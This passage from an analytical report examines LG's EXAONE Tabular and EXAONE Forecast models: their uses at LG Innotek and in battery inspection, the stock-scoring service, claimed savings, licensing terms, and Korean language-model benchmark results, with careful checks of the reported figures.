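The foundation model would save $500 a month, which might not cover its licence and graphics processor. It could still be worthwhile if it spared engineers from tuning and retraining separate tree models for many products.

The company should also check whether the difference between the models is reliable. A three-month test covers 13 weeks. If the two models were equally good, a given model would have the lower cost in at least nine of those weeks about 13% of the time, and in at least ten about 5% of the time. Repeating the test with earlier cut-off dates would give more evidence. If the factory expects to change suppliers, it should also hold out all the cells from one past supplier and test each model on them.

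The same approach works for sales or energy forecasts, with the seasonal naive rule added to the comparison. To test EXAONE Forecast, the company would have to send LG the earlier data, withhold the latest months and score the forecasts itself.

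## How is LG using and selling the two models?

LG Group companies use EXAONE Tabular in manufacturing and EXAONE Forecast to predict sales and raw-material prices. LG also sells stock forecasts to investors outside the group. In September 2026, hospitals, drug makers and banks were still prospective users of EXAONE Tabular. Nearly all the evidence about how the models are used comes from LG companies, whose public descriptions include no accuracy figures for either model in actual use.

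| Model | Use | Status in mid-September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EXAONE Tabular | Adapting predictions to process changes at LG Innotek | In use, with a wider rollout planned |
| EXAONE Tabular | Detecting battery cell defects | In use, according to LG |
| EXAONE Tabular | Healthcare, drug production and loan defaults | Trials planned or uses proposed |
| EXAONE Forecast | Product demand and raw-material prices at LG Electronics and LG Energy Solution | In use |
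| EXAONE Forecast | Four-week outlook for about 8,000 Korean and US stocks | On sale |
| EXAONE Forecast | Bonds and commodities | Planned |

### Battery cells

On 7 August, LG was still planning its trials of EXAONE Tabular. Three were listed for the second half of the year: predicting defects from battery cell inspections, disease risk from clinical data, and late payments and defaults from financial data. On 9 September, Eo wrote that the model was "already deployed" in processes such as battery cell defect detection.

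That is 33 days from plan to deployment. The work may have begun before August, or LG may count a trial on a production line as deployment. Eo does not name the factory or say how many cells the model checks. The article also doesn't compare the model's missed faults and false alarms with those of the previous system, a comparison another battery maker would need.

### What did LG Innotek time?

LG Innotek, which makes camera modules and semiconductor substrates, has given the most specific account. At an LG event on 14 September, its manager in charge of AI adoption said EXAONE Tabular had cut "model response" time by about 85%.

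The figure refers to how much new data the factory must collect after a process changes. According to ZDNet Korea, the manager said that retraining the earlier machine-learning model took at least 14 days of production data, or more than 300 hours. EXAONE Tabular needed at most 50 hours of data, which it uses as support rows. LG did not publish the calculation, but these numbers reproduce the result:

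$$1 - \frac{50}{14 \times 24} = 1 - \frac{50}{336} \approx 85\%$$

The 85% therefore refers to the time needed to respond to process changes, not to the model's prediction speed or error rate. Some reports are unclear about this. The headline of 서 (2026), *LG이노텍, 엑사원으로 공정변화 예측 85% 빨라졌다*, describes the prediction of process changes as 85% faster, but the article describes response time.

A shorter wait can still be valuable. If a process changes every $T$ hours and a model needs $w$ hours of new data, the model is up to date for a share of the time equal to

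$$1 - \frac{w}{T}$$

With a change every 90 days, the old model would be up to date 84% of the time and EXAONE Tabular 98%. With a change every two weeks, the old model would never be up to date, while EXAONE Tabular would be up to date 85% of the time.

These numbers depend on 50 hours of data being enough for accurate predictions. The manager said only that the predictions were good enough to convince customers, and LG Innotek did not say how well the old model would have done with the same 50 hours. Retraining a boosted tree usually takes little time, so most of the 14 days was probably spent waiting for data. If a tree trained on 50 hours of new data plus the older records was nearly as accurate, the factory could have had most of the saving without a foundation model. LG's claim is plausible, since foundation models do best on small tables, but this comparison is needed to test it.

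It is also unclear whether LG Innotek uses the version of the model that LG submitted to TabArena. ZDNet Korea gives the model's size as about 26 million parameters, while the released classifier and regressor each have about 21 million. The 26 million figure may be a mistake, or the factory may have a newer version.

LG Innotek plans to extend its use of the model to all its manufacturing. By the end of 2026, LG AI Research plans to let the model predict several columns at once and reason in steps. In 2027 it wants to build a larger version that also accepts text.

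### Hospitals, drug makers and banks

Eo writes that validation in healthcare and finance would start in the second half of 2026. At the September event, Lee Hwa-young, LG AI Research's head of business development, said that, for example, a hospital could predict how an intensive-care patient's condition will change, and a drug maker could predict quality and energy use during production. iNews24 reports that Lee spoke of very strong demand from outside LG, but the press coverage names no hospital, drug maker or bank that uses EXAONE Tabular.

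The data in the hospital example would need more preparation than an inspection table. Heart rate and blood pressure are time series, so the hospital would first have to turn them into rows, perhaps one per patient per hour, with columns for the latest readings and recent changes. A fair test would also need to keep all of a patient's rows in either the training data or the test data.

### Forecasts for LG and for investors

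황 reported in August that LG Electronics and LG Energy Solution use EXAONE Forecast to predict product demand and raw-material prices. LG was already using AI to forecast demand in 2024, according to Asia Economy's *Im Woohyeong, LG AI Research Institute Executive Director*. LG has not said which methods EXAONE Forecast replaced or how much it improved the forecasts.

The stock service has a longer public record. It scores each stock on its expected price movement over the next four weeks and explains the score in writing. LG AI Research developed it with the London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG), which presented it in Seoul in November 2025 (The Korea Times, 2025). The service first covered US stocks. On 7 July 2026, LG signed an agreement with Koscom, a Korean financial IT company, to add Korean ones. *LG AI연구원·코스콤, 한국 주식시장 예측 AI 서비스 구축* (황, 2026) puts the number of Korean stocks at 2,500,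 which leaves about 5,500 US stocks in the total of 8,000.

EXAONE Forecast is only one part of this service. The scores come from EXAONE Business Intelligence, a system in which several AI agents analyse data, make forecasts and write the explanations. It draws on an average of about 20,000 news articles, financial records and disclosures per company. An LSEG executive quoted by The Korea Times credited the EXAONE language model. So even a good record of stock predictions would not show how much EXAONE Forecast contributed.

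LG has not published such a record. In its statement, LG AI Research says that it and Koscom will keep checking the evidence behind the scores and the quality of the explanations, but does not mention publishing how often the forecasts come true. The Koscom manager who spoke in September said the main value of financial AI was in quickly combining scattered information. Having that information in one place could help an analyst even if the scores did not predict anything.

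An investor could test the scores by comparing them with each stock's return over the following four weeks. A year has only 13 such periods. Suppose the average correlation was 0.05, which can be valuable in finance, and it varied between periods with a standard deviation of 0.10. The standard error after a year would be

$$\frac{0.10}{\sqrt{13}} \approx 0.028$$

The average would be less than two standard errors above zero, so even a useful service might not prove itself in its first year.

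ZDNet Korea names South Korea's National Pension Service as one of the customers for LG's financial AI. According to a headline from three days before that report, LG and the fund are building an AI system to forecast exchange rates. A customer of this size is evidence of demand, but the fund has not published an assessment of LG's forecasts.

### Where do the reported savings come from?

Lee said in September that "each project" with LG affiliates was saving tens of billions of won (10 billion won is about $7 million), according to iNews24. ZDNet Korea's report on the same event says only "some projects" produced savings or extra profit of that size.

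The second version is easier to believe. LG says it has solved more than 100 industrial problems with AI since 2020. If each solution had saved 20 billion won, the total would be at least two trillion won, or about $1.4 billion. Lee may have meant only the largest projects. The reports do not say whether the savings are annual, who calculated them, or what baseline costs LG used.

Most of these savings cannot have come from EXAONE Tabular, because they cover about five years of work and LG was still planning its trials of the model in August 2026. The work includes automated chemical plants, quality inspection and price forecasts. Some of the forecasting savings may come from EXAONE Forecast or from earlier systems, but LG has not separated the two.

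In 2024, LG Innotek announced that AI had cut defects in high-end camera modules by up to 90%. That result came from a different system than EXAONE Tabular, whose figure is 85%, though readers could easily confuse the two. Asia Economy's *LG Innotek Introduces AI in Camera Module Process* describes the earlier system, which LG Innotek began developing in 2021 and trained on tens of millions of data points. LG Innotek has not given a saving in won for the 85% figure.

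LG Innotek's account is the closest thing to a customer's report on EXAONE Tabular. It comes from a manager who has seen the model in use, but who works for an LG company and was speaking at an LG event.

### What can other companies use?

EXAONE Tabular's code has a permissive licence that allows commercial use, but its weights (the trained parameters) are licensed only for non-commercial research and education. LG AI Research warns that installing the software does not give a company commercial rights to the weights.

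The code alone is of little use to a manufacturer. It can load other weights for the same network, but the manufacturer would have to produce them, and LG's package contains only the prediction software, not the generator of artificial tables. In practice, the manufacturer needs the separate commercial licence that Eo mentions. Eo gives no price, and LG declined to give a sales target in September.

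The model page showed 153,561 downloads in one month. Many people are evidently trying the model, but such counts can include repeated and automated downloads, and they do not measure how many customers pay for it.

In Korea, LG mainly plans to install the model on customers' own computers, working with its IT services affiliate LG CNS. The model is small enough to run on a modest graphics processor and works without an outside network connection, so it suits factories that do not want inspection data to leave the site. Abroad, LG plans to offer predictions through a cloud service and is in talks with cloud companies. Asked about Samsung Electronics, Lee said LG would supply the model if Samsung wanted it, though the two companies are not known to be negotiating.

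Lee also hopes that use by other Korean companies will build up industrial knowledge and improve LG's technology. It is unclear how this would work with on-site installation, which prevents LG from getting the customer's records.

A company considering TabFM instead should check Google's licence for the weights as well as the code, because a model that can be downloaded may not be licensed for commercial use.

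LG does not appear to have released EXAONE Forecast, so outside customers can use it only through products that contain it, such as the stock scores.

### Does Korean factory data give LG an advantage?

Lim Woo-hyung argues that industrial data can set Korean AI apart, but this argument fits EXAONE Tabular poorly because LG trained the model only on artificial tables. *임우형 LG AI연구원장 "AI 경쟁, 성능만으론 안돼…전문가 AI로 승부수"* (장, 2026) reports that LG used more than 100 million of these tables.

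Factory data is still useful as support rows, but a battery maker could give the same rows to TabFM or train a boosted tree on them. The company that owns the data therefore has the advantage whichever model it uses.

LG could also use its knowledge of factories to make its artificial tables more realistic. Haugland and colleagues reduced forecasting errors in one industrial field this way. Eo, however, presents it as a strength that LG's generator is not tied to any industry.

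LG's access to factories is probably a bigger advantage than its data. Lee Soon-young, head of LG's Data Intelligence Lab, cited a "deep understanding of on-site industrial realities" as well as data, according to The Asia Business Daily. LG's affiliates can provide places to test a model, engineers who know which mistakes are expensive, and the first customers. Google would have to find industrial partners to provide these.

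The strategy also gives LG a field in which it can compete while its language models trail. On 13 August, six days after the announcement about EXAONE Tabular and EXAONE Forecast, the testing company Artificial Analysis published scores for four Korean language models. Its index combines nine tests, including coding, scientific reasoning and the use of software tools. The figures come from 서 (2026), in *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두(종합)*:

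| Developer | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Motif Technologies | Motif 3 | 47 |
| Upstage | Solar Open 2 | 37 |
| SK Telecom | A.X-K2 | 35 |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 |

The first K-EXAONE, less than a third the size of LG's new model, scored 32 in January, according to Asia Economy's *LG Unveils Proprietary AI Foundation Model "K-ExaOne," Ranks 7th Globally*. The index may have changed since then, so the scores do not prove that the model got worse. 박 (2026) reported in *'K-엑사원' 독파모 3차수 진출…LG "글로벌 프런티어 AI 도전"* that Lim acknowledged the progress might look modest and described the larger size as a necessary step towards competing with the leading models.

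On 18 August, K-EXAONE passed the second round of the government's project to develop Korean foundation models. That round was due to eliminate one of the four teams. Of the 100 points, the index counted for 25, another government benchmark for 15, expert reviews for 35 and user reviews for 25. If the top index score of 47 earned all 25 points and the others earned points in proportion, LG would have been about 8.5 points behind Motif but only 2 behind SK Telecom. The ministry's formula may differ, but LG could make up a gap of that size on the other criteria.

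A ministry official said the reviewers were also checking whether any model was too closely optimised for particular tests. LG now says it cares more about usefulness and cost than about benchmark scores, although it introduced EXAONE Tabular and EXAONE Forecast to the public by citing their leaderboard ranks.

LG is pursuing both kinds of model, but EXAONE Tabular is far smaller and cheaper to train than K-EXAONE 2.0. LG can therefore compete with Google on tables, though small companies can also compete with LG. A lead in accuracy may not last, so LG's sales are likely to depend more on price, installation and support, and on whether companies outside the group get results similar to LG Innotek's.
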